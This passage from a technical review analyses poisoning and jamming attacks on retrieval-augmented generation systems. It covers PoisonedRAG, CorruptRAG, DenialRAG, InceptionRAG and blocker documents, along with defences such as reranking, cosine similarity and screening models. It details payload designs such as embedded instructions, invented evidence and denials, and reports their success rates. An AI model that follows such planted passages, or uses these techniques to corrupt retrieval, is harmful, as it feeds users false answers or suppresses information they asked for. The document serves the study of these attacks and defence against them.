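Li and colleagues worked on speed. Their rerun of the original code took about four hours on one graphics processor to produce a single passage, mostly because it calculated gradients separately for each question. They replaced the questions in each batch with the average of their vectors, $\bar{E}_Q$, which cut the time to 15 minutes on the same hardware. For the dot product this changes nothing in the objective, because

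$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} E_Q(q)^\top E_P(a) = \bar{E}_Q^\top E_P(a)$$

Fifty passages would take about 12.5 hours of processor time instead of 200. The faster version had similar or better success rates in most tests, but its results with a single passage varied widely between runs on the two Contriever models.

They also removed the need for sample questions by tuning each passage to match the average vector of a group of corpus passages. When poisoned passages made up 0.01% of the corpus, or about one passage in ArguAna and six in the finance collection, both Contriever models retrieved them for more than 80% of questions in each collection. The attack barely affected DPR and Dragon+, a 2023 retriever.

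Li and colleagues conclude that HotFlip works less well on more advanced and recent retrievers, but their results only partly support this. DPR, from 2020, was among the hardest to attack, while the newer Contriever was the easiest. HotFlip still worked on Dragon+ when the attacker had its parameters and sample questions. A retriever's training method seems to matter more than its age, and the length of its vectors accounts for part of the difference.

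### Dot product and cosine similarity

When a retriever scores passages by dot product, an attacker can raise a passage's score by reducing the angle between its vector and the question's, or by lengthening the passage vector. If the questions are varied, reducing the angle soon reaches a limit, because moving the passage vector towards some questions moves it away from others. Lengthening it raises the score for every question whose vector is less than 90 degrees from the passage's.

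Li and colleagues found that, with Contriever on ArguAna, ordinary passages had an average vector length of 1.69 and poisoned ones 8.51, about five times as long. At that length, a poisoned passage with a cosine of only 0.2 to the question scores 1.70 times the question vector's length, slightly more than the 1.69 scored by an average-length ordinary passage pointing exactly at the question. With Dragon+, the average lengths were 65.65 for ordinary passages and 70.87 for poisoned ones, only 8% longer, so a poisoned passage has to match the question's direction almost as well as an ordinary one does.

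Cosine similarity removes the advantage of long vectors. Zhong and colleagues tested this by capping the length of Contriever's passage vectors. When only direction counted, the success rate of an attack with 50 poisoned passages on Natural Questions fell from 99.4% to 0.0%. The paper doesn't describe tuning new passages for the changed score, as a well-informed attacker would, so the 0.0% may overstate the protection. Even without an attack, the change reduced the share of questions with a correct passage in the top 20 from 56.7% to 49.8%. Contriever, like most retrievers of this kind, was trained with the dot product.

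Cosine similarity had much less effect on PoisonedRAG. The table gives F1 for its two versions, as Zou and colleagues measured it.

| Dataset | Black-box, dot product | Black-box, cosine | White-box, dot product | White-box, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| HotpotQA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MS MARCO | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

With cosine similarity on MS MARCO, the attacker who tuned the passage's wording did worse than the one who copied the question into it (query inclusion). Switching to cosine similarity can therefore disable an attack that depends on vector length, but it does nothing against query inclusion, which depends on the vector's direction.

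### Reranking

The experiments so far pass the retriever's top results straight to the language model. Many current systems add a reranker, which rescores a longer list of candidates and keeps only the best. It is typically a cross-encoder, a network that reads the question and passage together instead of comparing two separately computed vectors. This is too slow for a whole corpus but practical for the retriever's candidates. A passage that was retrieved because of its long vector loses that advantage, since the cross-encoder doesn't use the vector.

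*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (ICML 2026) reports that reranking makes earlier attacks much less effective. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) give figures for a system that cuts documents into small chunks and later reranks passages. The table shows attack success rate (ASR) in per cent on Natural Questions with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Joint-GCG tunes its text against the retriever and the language model together. CRCP is Nie and colleagues' own attack, designed to work despite chunking and reranking.

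| Attack | Retriever only | Chunking and reranking added |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 88.20 | 13.25 |
| RAG Paradox | 90.17 | 15.13 |
| Joint-GCG | 94.33 | 32.16 |
| CRCP | 92.81 | 92.19 |

PoisonedRAG fell to between 12% and 15% on all six language models tested, so the drop doesn't depend on one model. However, chunking and reranking were added together, and chunking may account for much of the effect. The smallest chunks in the study were 128 characters, or about 20 words, compared with the 100-word chunks that Lewis and colleagues used. Chunks that short can separate the copied question from the payload. Nie and colleagues found that, at 128 characters, a poisoned document's best chunk kept a median of 0.32 of the document's retrieval score for PoisonedRAG and 0.81 for CRCP. They also argue that rerankers give high scores to coherent passages that answer the question directly.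 An uncut PoisonedRAG passage seems to fit that description, since it contains the question followed by an explicit answer.

*SilentRetrieval* (2026) tests reranking without this complication, though only on its own attack, which keeps its text fluent. A small reranker lowered the share of questions with a poisoned passage in the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%, and two stronger ones lowered it to 68.9% and 68.4%. Combining the small reranker with hybrid retrieval, which uses both keyword and vector scores, lowered it to 67.3%. These reductions are small compared with the drop in Nie and colleagues' experiment, probably because a cross-encoder lowers the ranking of a poisoned passage less when its text already reads naturally.

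CRCP kept its success rate by making each chunk work as a complete poisoned passage. Its objective rewards a high retriever score, a high reranker score and closeness to the question throughout the chunk, and it penalises text whose score changes when the chunk boundary moves. When Nie and colleagues removed the reranker term, ASR with GPT-4o fell from 92.2% to 55.8%. Removing the closeness term instead lowered it to 43.4%. With the retriever score alone, ASR was 14.2%, about the same as PoisonedRAG's.

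This attacker needs access to a reranker as well as the question. The main version of CRCP uses a substitute with the same general design as the real reranker, and the fallback sends queries to a reranker and reads its scores. Nie and colleagues report that a cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO works well enough as the substitute, because text tuned for one reranker also works on others of the same design. If so, rerankers differ from retrievers, where wording tuned for one almost never worked on another. The attack in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* makes very small changes to readable text to get it past the reranker, and can remain effective with a single inserted document.

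## Making the model give a chosen false answer

Once a poisoned passage is in the top-k, its payload has to change the answer. Attackers have tried instructing the model, inventing evidence for the false answer, and disputing the correct one. Two attacks from 2026 spread the payload over several passages. Most of the attacks below use query inclusion or something close to it, so differences between them come mainly from the payload.

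### Embedded instructions

The simplest payload tells the model to give the attacker's answer to the target question. RSB includes a black-box version, which puts the question before this instruction, and a white-box version, which tunes the text before the instruction using the retriever's parameters. Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on GPT-4o-mini. The black-box version had an attack success rate of 94% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 90% on MS MARCO. The white-box version's success rate was at most three percentage points higher.

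The attack works because the model receives the system's standing instruction, the retrieved passages and the question as one text. Developers train models to follow instructions, and nothing in that text reliably marks the passages as content the model shouldn't obey. Zhang and colleagues argue that safety training has focused on what users type and neglected harmful content in retrieved passages.

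A passage that only instructs the model to give the false answer fails if the model doesn't obey. In *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026), a single passage of this kind succeeded on 34% to 99% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. Such instructions are also conspicuous, because reference texts rarely contain them. In tests on Natural Questions by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the attack success rate was 78% without a defence. Warning the model about instructions in its sources lowered the rate only to 63%. When a second language model screened the passages, it flagged 95% of the poisoned ones, and the rate fell to 6%.

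Injection appeared weaker in an earlier comparison by Zou and colleagues (2024), who used it as a baseline with PaLM 2, a 2023 model. It succeeded on 62% of questions from Natural Questions, far below PoisonedRAG. They put the target question inside the instruction instead of in front of it, and retrieval was worse, with an F1 of 0.73 compared with 0.91 in RSB. On HotpotQA, where nearly all the injected passages reached the model, the same baseline succeeded on 93% of questions.

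HijackRAG, an attack from 2024, combines query inclusion with prewritten templates meant to override the model's normal behaviour. RSB doesn't test it. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it against Gemini 2.0 Flash, using two poisoned passages and retrieving ten passages per query.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HijackRAG | 42.0 | 49.2 | 41.0 |
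| Plain instruction | 55.3 | 80.0 | 38.3 |
| PoisonedRAG | 32.3 | 76.2 | 51.3 |

The figures are ASR in per cent. HijackRAG's templates did worse than a plain instruction on two of the three datasets, but they were harder to filter. Under FilterRAG, a defence that detects unusual keyword frequency, HijackRAG succeeded on 23.3% of Natural Questions targets and the plain instruction on 0.3%. All the figures come from a paper promoting a competing attack, so they may not show HijackRAG's best performance.

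### False evidence

PoisonedRAG surrounds the false answer with plausible detail. In the Tim Cook example, the passage describes an invented change of leadership at OpenAI. The model gives the false answer because the system instructs it to answer from the supplied text. RAG systems are designed so that a retrieved passage overrides what the model learned in training, since the passage may be newer.

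Zou and colleagues write each payload $I$ to meet what they call the generation condition. The model should give the attacker's answer $a$ when $I$ is the only passage it sees:

$$\text{LLM}\big(p_{\text{sys}},\, q,\, \{I\}\big) = a$$

The attacker tests each passage on its own, reasoning that one that produces the false answer alone is more likely to do so alongside other retrieved passages. The attacker has no access to the target system's model, so they use an auxiliary model instead. The auxiliary model writes a passage for the question and the false answer, then answers the question from that passage. If it doesn't give the false answer, it writes another passage. After a fixed number of failures, the attacker uses the last passage written. With GPT-4 as the auxiliary model, writing a passage took an average of 1.2 to 2.7 queries, depending on the dataset.

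Zou and colleagues considered tuning the payload with gradients but decided against it because the parameters of commercial models are secret, tuning takes a lot of computation, and text tuned on one model may not work on another. When they tested a gradient-tuned payload as a baseline, none of its passages reached the top five retrieved results, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 2% or less.

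Meeting the generation condition doesn't guarantee success, because the test uses a different model from the one under attack and leaves out the genuine passages. PoisonedRAG compensates by using five poisoned passages, which can fill all five places. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues limited it to one passage per question, its ASR on Natural Questions was 69% with GPT-4o-mini and 52% with GPT-4o.

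### PoisonedRAG's 97% and RSB's 62%

Zou and colleagues tested the black-box version of the attack with five poisoned passages per question. With PaLM 2 as the answering model, they reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. Across eight models, ASR on Natural Questions ranged from 88% to 97%. When the passages did not include a copy of the question, an average of only 2.4 of the five reached the model, but ASR was still 69%.

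Zhang and colleagues ran the same code for RSB and got an ASR of 62% on Natural Questions. Retrieval F1 was 0.96 in both studies, so retrieval did not cause the difference. They used GPT-4o-mini to answer the questions because Google had withdrawn PaLM 2. GPT-4o-mini also replaced GPT-4, which Zou and colleagues had used as the auxiliary model. Zhang and colleagues varied both models to find out which change mattered. The table gives the ASR of the black-box version in per cent.

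| Auxiliary model | GPT-4o-mini answers | GPT-4 answers | GPT-4.1 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 73 | 63 | 73 |
| GPT-4 | 79 | 80 | 85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 81 | 84 |

Using GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, instead of GPT-4o-mini to write the passages raised the attack success rate from 62% to 84%, with the same answering model. Even after the maximum number of attempts, GPT-4o-mini often failed to write a passage that made it give the false answer itself, so the attack inserted passages that had failed this test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more persuasively, and that some models resist the request because it conflicts with their safety training.

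The auxiliary model explains much but not all of the gap. With GPT-4 in both roles, Zou and colleagues got 97%, or 92% when people judged the answers, while Zhang and colleagues got 80%. For the white-box version, the same pairing gave 99% in one study and 63% in the other. The studies also used different target questions, similarity measures and ways of matching answers, any of which could account for the rest.

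Zhang and colleagues kept GPT-4o-mini as the default auxiliary model because of cost. They estimated that one PoisonedRAG run on Natural Questions would cost about $10 with GPT-4o-mini, $96 with GPT-4.1 and $390 with GPT-4, or $150, $1,440 and $5,850 over 15 datasets. But each run covers 100 target questions, so an attacker targeting just one would pay only about a dollar to use GPT-4.1. RSB's default figures therefore probably understate what PoisonedRAG can do, and they may also understate CorruptRAG-AK, which used the same auxiliary model. Plain injection needs no auxiliary model, so this doesn't affect its results.

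### Passages that dispute the correct answer

An attacker who can add only one passage can't outnumber the genuine ones, so CorruptRAG uses a passage that describes them as out of date. CorruptRAG-AS inserts the correct and false answers into a fixed template. In CorruptRAG-AK, a language model rewrites the resulting text, and the attacker checks the new version much as in PoisonedRAG, by having the model answer the question from it.

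Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to language models' tendency to favour recent information. A RAG system should accept genuine corrections, but the model usually can't distinguish them from false ones. With one poisoned passage per question on Natural Questions, the attack success rate against GPT-4o-mini was 97% for CorruptRAG-AS and 95% for CorruptRAG-AK. The screening model that flagged 95% of the passages with instructions flagged only 10% of CorruptRAG's, and the attack success rate stayed above 90%.

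Adding correct passages weakens an attack that only asserts a false answer more than one that also disputes the correct answer. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues added such passages, the attack success rate (ASR) of PoisonedRAG with one poisoned passage fell from 69% to 14%, while that of CorruptRAG-AS fell from 97% to 80%. CorruptRAG's payload already dismisses the correct answer, so each extra passage supporting it has less effect.

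They also moved the copied question from the start of the passage to the end, which lowered ASR from 97% to 78% for CorruptRAG-AS and from 95% to 87% for CorruptRAG-AK. The retriever returned the passages just as often, so the question must have been helping the payload as well as retrieval. Zou and colleagues had suspected the same of PoisonedRAG. A question followed by its answer may look like a direct response to the user.

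CorruptRAG-AS affects little beyond the exact question it targets. If an attacker uses it to plant the wrong century as the answer to "What century do we live in?", the system still answers correctly when someone asks whether we live in that century. CorruptRAG-AK is meant to affect the answers to such related questions too.

RSB's results for the two versions of CorruptRAG on Natural Questions, 89% and 88%, must come from tests with several poisoned passages per question. Zhang and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.95 for the two versions, but a single poisoned passage can score at most 0.33 when five passages are retrieved (k = 5). CorruptRAG's perfect F1 on HotpotQA is possible only with five poisoned passages. The results therefore don't show how well the attack works when limited to one.

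AuthChain, from 2025, also uses a single passage. It backs the false answer with a chain of invented citations to experts or institutions and doesn't mention the correct answer. Zhurekbay and colleagues compared it with single-passage PoisonedRAG, which only asserts the false answer. With GPT-4o-mini, ASR rose from 49% to 73% on Natural Questions, from 65% to 82% on HotpotQA and from 40% to 63% on MS MARCO. The test combined the evidence chain with the appeal to authority, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

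DenialRAG (August 2026) builds on AuthChain. One call to a language model identifies the type of answer needed and the names and details in the question. A second call writes a passage of up to 100 words that asserts the false answer, includes those details, and ends by citing a record or institution. DenialRAG adds an explicit denial, which names the correct answer and gives a supposed reason why earlier sources got it wrong. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised ASR to 84%, 87% and 84% on the same three datasets.

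DenialRAG and CorruptRAG-AS both name the correct answer and call it wrong, but DenialRAG also gives a reason for the supposed mistake. Zhurekbay and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they present DenialRAG as a break with attacks that avoid the correct answer or treat it only indirectly. Their experiments include CorruptRAG-AK but not CorruptRAG-AS, so they don't show how much the added reason helps compared with the closest earlier attack.

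They did test what each part of their own passage contributes. The table gives the mean ASR in per cent across Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-flash.

| Version of the passage | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 79.0 | 76.8 | 70.2 | 75.3 |
| Denial cut to one sentence | 75.8 | 73.5 | 62.8 | 70.7 |
| Denial without naming the correct answer | 70.8 | 70.2 | 58.5 | 66.5 |
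| Details from the question left out | 69.5 | 67.2 | 59.0 | 65.2 |
| Denial moved to the end | 65.0 | 67.8 | 57.2 | 63.3 |
| No denial | 58.5 | 64.2 | 52.0 | 58.2 |

Removing the denial lowered the attack's success rate by 17.1 percentage points on average, the largest drop on every dataset. A single sentence stating that the correct answer is wrong provided most of the benefit, and the elaborate explanation added less. The denial's placement mattered more than its length. Putting it at the end of the passage raised the success rate by only about five points compared with having no denial. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a late denial gives the model more opportunity to settle on the correct answer.

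They attribute the loss from leaving out the question's details partly to retrieval. Retrieval probably explains only a small part of it, because every DenialRAG passage also begins with the whole question. CorruptRAG-AK's single passages start the same way, and in the main comparison of attacks they reached the top five for at least 98% of questions on each dataset. A passage that discusses the people or dates in the question may just be more convincing.

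A denial can fail when the model relies on its own knowledge rather than the passage. With GPT-5.5, DenialRAG succeeded on fewer than half of the questions in each dataset.

### False answers spread over several passages

All the payloads so far put the false answer in one passage, where a filter that reads passages individually can find it. InceptionRAG divides it between two. One passage attaches the false answer to a stand-in, something similar to the subject of the question. The other says that the stand-in and the real subject share the same answer. In the example of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, the question is who won the 2018 World Cup and the false answer is Argentina. One passage says Argentina won the 2016 Olympic tournament, and the other says the same team won both competitions. In symbols, with $e$ for the real subject and $e'$ for the stand-in,

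$$\text{value}(e') = a \quad\text{and}\quad \text{value}(e) = \text{value}(e') \;\Rightarrow\; \text{value}(e) = a$$

Neither passage alone contains enough to produce the false answer, so neither meets PoisonedRAG's generation condition. InceptionRAG shows that this condition, which Zou and colleagues called necessary, is necessary only if each passage has to work on its own.

With two poisoned passages and ten retrieval slots, InceptionRAG had an attack success rate (ASR) of 88.0% on Natural Questions, 90.3% on HotpotQA and 83.3% on MS MARCO, all with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Splitting the false claim between the two passages accounts for only part of this success. InceptionRAG also adds a short suffix to each passage, one presenting its passage as verified and the other telling the model to connect the two statements. Without the suffixes, ASR was 42.0%, 66.0% and 40.0%, respectively. A plain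 instruction had a higher ASR than the version without suffixes on Natural Questions (55.3%) and HotpotQA (80.0%).

InceptionRAG finds its suffixes largely by trial and error. It first searches for one pair that works across many questions. If that pair fails on a question, the attacker tries similar pairs against the target system, with a limit of 25 queries per question. On Natural Questions, the general pair alone had a success rate of 50.0%, and the search for each question raised this to 88.0%. On HotpotQA, the search raised the rate from 65.0% to 90.3%. The other attacks in the comparison did not search against the target system, so the gap between them and InceptionRAG reflects extra access as well as a different payload.

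Because the model has to combine two statements, a weaker model may fail to draw the conclusion. ASR on Natural Questions was 46% with Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model. The attack also fails if the system answers from each passage separately, but this makes genuine multi-hop questions harder to answer.

The attack in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, September 2026) spreads a false claim more thinly, across five inserted passages that each consist mostly of ordinary text on the topic. Some give slanted context or connect the question to ideas associated with the false answer. Others blur the difference between the correct and false answers or assume the false one is true, and one passage states it briefly. None of them mentions the correct answer. The passages are meant to make the model give the false answer through their combined effect.

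The experiments covered 108 configurations, combining two datasets, three retrievers, three values of k, three corpus arrangements and two language models. A linear regression estimated how much each choice changed ASR when the others stayed the same. Raising k from 2 to 5 increased ASR by 7.6 percentage points. Adding a second, clean copy of the corpus lowered it by 8.4 points, but poisoning that copy as well raised it by 11.0, leaving it only about 2.6 points higher than with a single poisoned corpus. The second copy helped because its text was clean, so an attacker who could poison both copies could cancel the benefit.

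Pereira and colleagues interpret the effect of k as a sign that weak hints add up. That is plausible, since at k = 2 at most two of the five passages can reach the model. However, a larger k also makes the model more likely to receive the one passage that states the false answer most openly. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations. Its coefficients measure differences between configurations, not the attack's overall success rate.

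To measure how visible the poison is, Pereira and colleagues score every sentence from 0 to 100 and combine the scores for each passage:

$$\Delta = 0.45\,(100\,\pi_P) + 0.35\,\bar{P} + 0.20\,P_{\max}$$

Here $\pi_P$ is the share of sentences scoring at least 70, $\bar{P}$ the average score and $P_{\max}$ the highest. If the last of five sentences scores 80 and the others score 0, the total is 9 + 5.6 + 16 = 30.6, just above the threshold of 30 at which a passage counts as suspicious. If all five sentences score 80, the total is 89. Most of the text from micro-collaborative poisoning scored as normal, unlike the text from a direct attack. This is partly because the measure gives the most points for stating the false answer, which the attack is designed to do sparingly. A detector that compares passages with one another could give a different result.

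### Whether elaborate payloads earn their cost

An attacker can write a plain instruction without an auxiliary model or knowledge of the correct answer. The table compares this approach with more elaborate payloads on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model in every case. The first column comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the second from Zhurekbay and colleagues, and the third from Zhang and colleagues. All figures are attack success rates (ASR) in per cent.

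| Attack | CorruptRAG experiments, one passage | DenialRAG experiments, one passage | RSB, several passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 85 | 86 | 94 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 69 | 49 | 62 |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 97 | – | 89 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 95 | 79 | 88 |
| AuthChain | – | 73 | – |
| DenialRAG | – | 84 | – |

The plain instruction has the highest rate in two of the three columns. In RSB it reached 94%, while even the passages that GPT-4.1 wrote for PoisonedRAG reached 84%. PoisonedRAG's rate with one passage differs by 20 points between the first two columns, partly because Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the unpoisoned system answered correctly, so small gaps in the table mean little. But the instruction beats PoisonedRAG by at least 16 points in every column, and Zhang and colleagues note that simple injection often rivals more complex attacks. An attacker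 gains little from a more elaborate payload against an undefended system running a model like GPT-4o-mini.

The wording of the payload made a large difference when the corpus contained more correct passages. On the medium expansion of Natural Questions (EX-M), which adds five correct passages per target question, Zhang and colleagues measured an ASR of 16% for black-box injection, 11% for PoisonedRAG and 50% for CorruptRAG-AK. Black-box injection failed mainly at retrieval, with an F1 of 0.20, or about one injected passage in the top five. PoisonedRAG got more passages retrieved than CorruptRAG-AK, with an F1 of 0.48 against 0.40, but succeeded far less often.

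Attacks that take more work than plain injection are also better at getting past filters. The screening model that nearly eliminated plain injection barely affected CorruptRAG. Under AVFilter, a defence that looks for passages attracting an abnormal share of the model's attention, InceptionRAG kept an ASR of 72.3% on Natural Questions, compared with 9.2% for plain injection and 16.7% for PoisonedRAG. CorruptRAG's extra work is looking up the correct answer, whereas InceptionRAG requires repeated queries to the system under attack.

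## Making the system refuse to answer

An attacker who wants to suppress an answer can succeed by making the system refuse to respond, without having to produce a convincing false answer. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) gives the examples of a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-generated summaries, a person who wants to hide a criminal record and an employee who wants to bury customer complaints.

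### Filling the top-k or planting one blocker

An attacker can cause a refusal by flooding the top-k with enough passages to take most or all of the k places, so that little or no genuine evidence reaches the model. Alternatively, the attacker can insert a single blocker document, which has to cause the refusal even though the other k − 1 passages may still contain the answer.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, distinguish two effects of inserted text. It pushes genuine passages out of the top-k ("information starvation"), and it affects the model directly ("context contamination"). Flooding uses both, but a blocker pushes out only one passage and so depends almost entirely on contamination. Shafran and colleagues tested the effect of losing one passage by retrieving four instead of five, with no blocker. Llama-2-7B stopped answering 10% of the questions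 it had answered before, Mistral-7B 5% and Vicuna-7B none. With a blocker among the five passages, the models stopped answering 66%, 47% and 39% respectively.

RSB uses three DoS attacks from Shafran and colleagues' study, but floods the top-k results with poisoned passages. On HotpotQA, one of the three attacks had a retrieval F1 of 1.00, so poisoned passages filled all five places. On Natural Questions, F1 was between 0.75 and 0.83, or about four poisoned passages in the top five. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini then refused 85% of questions when the passages contained an instruction, 87% when an auxiliary model had written them and 59% when a black-box search had produced them. A single blocker passage could cause far fewer refusals than this flooding.

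Extra passages help the attacker only if they work together. When Shafran and colleagues inserted three separately optimised blockers per question, the share of jammed questions fell from 66% to 46% for Llama-2-7B, from 47% to 28% for Mistral-7B and from 39% to 24% for Vicuna-7B. Each blocker worked about equally well alone, so the team suspects that the blockers interfered with one another. Interference may also explain why the search-built passages did worst in RSB.

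The 2024 paper that introduced the trigger-based attack BadRAG also proposed handwritten passages that describe the retrieved material as private. This approach works only with multiple passages. Shafran and colleagues found it completely ineffective with one.

### Whether anyone notices

Users can check a false answer against other sources, but a refusal gives them no claim to check. Refusals also look ordinary, because RAG systems often fail to answer even without an attack. Shafran and colleagues' unpoisoned test systems left between 7 and 51 of every 100 questions unanswered. In *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025), the unpoisoned system refused 13% of questions from Natural Questions and MS MARCO and 43% from HotpotQA. A user who gets a refusal caused by an attack will therefore probably assume that the corpus lacks the information.

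Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues disagree, and describe open refusals as conspicuous and easy to detect. Their view fits an operator better than a single user, who has little reason to suspect an attack. An operator who logs every response can search for refusals and notice when the system stops answering a question it used to answer. The operator would still have to distinguish these refusals from the many ordinary ones, which would be hard if the attack affected only a few questions.

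### Three ways to build a blocker

In the attack by Shafran and colleagues, the attacker can insert one document, edit it repeatedly and send questions to the system. The attacker knows the exact wording of the target question but not the retriever, the language model or the value of k. Each blocker is the target question, as in black-box PoisonedRAG, followed by a payload. More than 97% of the blockers reached the top five for their own question, and none did for any other target question.

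The attacks in the study aimed for three refusals, each giving a different reason: the model doesn't have enough information, answering could encourage harm, or the model cannot give false or misleading information.

The simplest payload, which takes no computation, is an instruction to ignore the other passages and respond with the chosen refusal.

An auxiliary model can write the payload instead. Shafran and colleagues used PoisonedRAG's method of writing and testing passages, with GPT-4 Turbo as the auxiliary model and the refusal as the planted answer. The passages usually described the answer as undisclosed, uncertain or too complicated to state, without including any commands.

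Shafran and colleagues' own contribution is a black-box search. It starts from a string of meaningless tokens and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random position in the string.
2. Create a batch of candidates, each with a different random token in that position.
3. Put each candidate in the corpus, ask the target question and record the response.
4. Keep the candidate whose response is most similar to the chosen refusal.

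The attacker measures similarity with an encoder of their own, $\hat{E}$, which can differ from the system's retriever. If $A_b$ is the response to candidate $b$ and $R$ is the chosen refusal, the search keeps

$$b^{*} = \arg\max_{b}\ \cos\big(\hat{E}(A_b),\, \hat{E}(R)\big)$$

The current string is always among the candidates, so a round that finds nothing better leaves it unchanged. The search stops when the system says it doesn't know or when many rounds pass without progress.

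A search took 160 rounds on average. For the smaller models, each round took about eight seconds on two graphics processors, so finding a blocker took roughly 21 minutes. It also required some 5,000 questions to the target system, each asked after a change to the inserted document. Shafran and colleagues assume that the system updates its index frequently, but on most public systems, thousands of edits to one page in a short time would be delayed or raise suspicion. An attacker could run the search on a private copy of the system, but would then need to know its components and much of its corpus.

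The search uses only the system's written responses, whereas many methods for finding adversarial text also use the model's output probabilities. To test whether probabilities would help, Shafran and colleagues adapted AutoDAN, a search method from jailbreaking research, and ran it on 20 questions with Llama-2-7B. It succeeded on 35% to 50% of questions when guided by response similarity and on 35% to 55% when guided by probabilities, depending on the refusal targeted. With only 20 questions, this difference is too small to show that probabilities help.

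### Jamming rates on models from 2023 and 2024

Shafran and colleagues drew 100 questions each from Natural Questions and MS MARCO. They tested six open models with two retrievers, Contriever and GTR. They counted a question as jammed if the system answered it, rightly or wrongly, without the blocker but didn't answer it with the blocker in the corpus. They excluded questions that the unpoisoned system failed to answer.

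GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each response was an answer, with a text search for "I don't know" as a backup. In a check of over a hundred responses, it agreed with human judgement more than 90% of the time. Similarity to the chosen refusal guides the attack's search, but it would have been a poor measure of success. One refusal, about how many seasons a television series had, had a similarity of only 0.34 to the chosen refusal and 0.78 to the original answer, probably because it discussed the series at length.

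The table gives the share of questions that search-built blockers jammed, in per cent. Each range covers both retrievers and all three refusals.

| Model | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (2023) | 60–72 | 58–65 |
| Llama-2-13B (2023) | 52–60 | 51–57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 59–73 | 44–54 |
| Vicuna-7B (2023) | 44–51 | 41–54 |
| Vicuna-13B (2023) | 34–50 | 31–44 |
| Mistral-7B (2023) | 32–45 | 28–44 |

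Jamming rates ranged from 28% to 73% and varied more by language model than by dataset. The blockers' wording caused most of the jamming. When the payload was a row of exclamation marks, the rate was 22% to 24% for Llama-2-7B, at most 10% for Mistral-7B and zero for Vicuna-7B.

The next table compares the three kinds of payload on Natural Questions with Contriever, in per cent. "No information" and "harm" are the excuses the attacker wanted the model to give.

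| Model | Instruction, no information | Auxiliary model, no information | Search, no information | Instruction, harm | Auxiliary model, harm | Search, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 87 | 47 | 61 | 80 | 32 | 68 |
| Llama-2-13B | 87 | 47 | 60 | 61 | 25 | 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73 | 53 | 67 | 47 | 33 | 73 |
| Vicuna-7B | 77 | 28 | 45 | 82 | 19 | 51 |
| Vicuna-13B | 86 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 11 | 42 |
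| Mistral-7B | 82 | 29 | 34 | 21 | 19 | 45 |

The plain instruction beat the search on every model for the "no information" refusal, and did so again on MS MARCO with Contriever. It was less successful for the other two refusals, and Shafran and colleagues conclude that these models are less likely to obey a command to refuse on grounds of harm or falsehood. But an attacker who only wants the question to go unanswered can choose whichever refusal is easiest to get, so the instruction is usually the most effective payload against these undefended models, and it also takes the least work to produce.

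Passages from the auxiliary model did worst, and their success depended heavily on which model wrote them. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo (2023) with Claude 3 Opus (2024) halved the success rate on average. For a question about where a film was shot, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a blocker saying that the details were elusive, and the system refused to answer. Claude instead wrote an accurate passage about the film's cast and release date, and the system answered. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes declined to write passages meant to make the system refuse on safety grounds.

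RSB's 87% for passages from an auxiliary model doesn't contradict this, because those passages filled about four of the five places. A model can easily disregard one vague passage among four informative ones, but it has little to answer from when four are vague.

### Weak transfer between models

A blocker built by search works mainly on the model that the attacker used to build it. When Shafran and colleagues moved blockers between the six models, leaving the rest of the system unchanged, the blockers jammed 0% to 19% of questions. On eight larger models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the range was 0% to 13%.

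Even these low rates may overstate how well the optimisation transfers between models. Blockers built using other models jammed 1% to 16% of questions on Llama-2-7B, a smaller share than the row of exclamation marks jammed in a separate test with fewer questions.

Unlike blocker documents, jailbreak prompts often transfer between models. Shafran and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the input the attacker controls. A jailbreaker writes nearly everything the model reads, whereas a blocker document is one of five passages in a prompt that also contains the system's instruction and the user's question.

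They also built blockers directly against three commercial models, using ten questions. The blockers jammed three questions on GPT-4o-mini, three on Gemini 1.5 Flash and one on GPT-4o. So the search can work on such models, but ten questions are too few to estimate how often it does.

### Safety scores and vulnerability to jamming

Shafran and colleagues report that models with higher safety scores were more vulnerable to jamming. Of the three 7B models they compared, Llama-2-7B had the best overall score on DecodingTrust, a 2023 trustworthiness benchmark, and the best score for avoiding toxic output. It was also the easiest to jam. They suggest that a model trained to avoid harmful answers refuses more readily, and that an attacker can use a blocker to exploit this.

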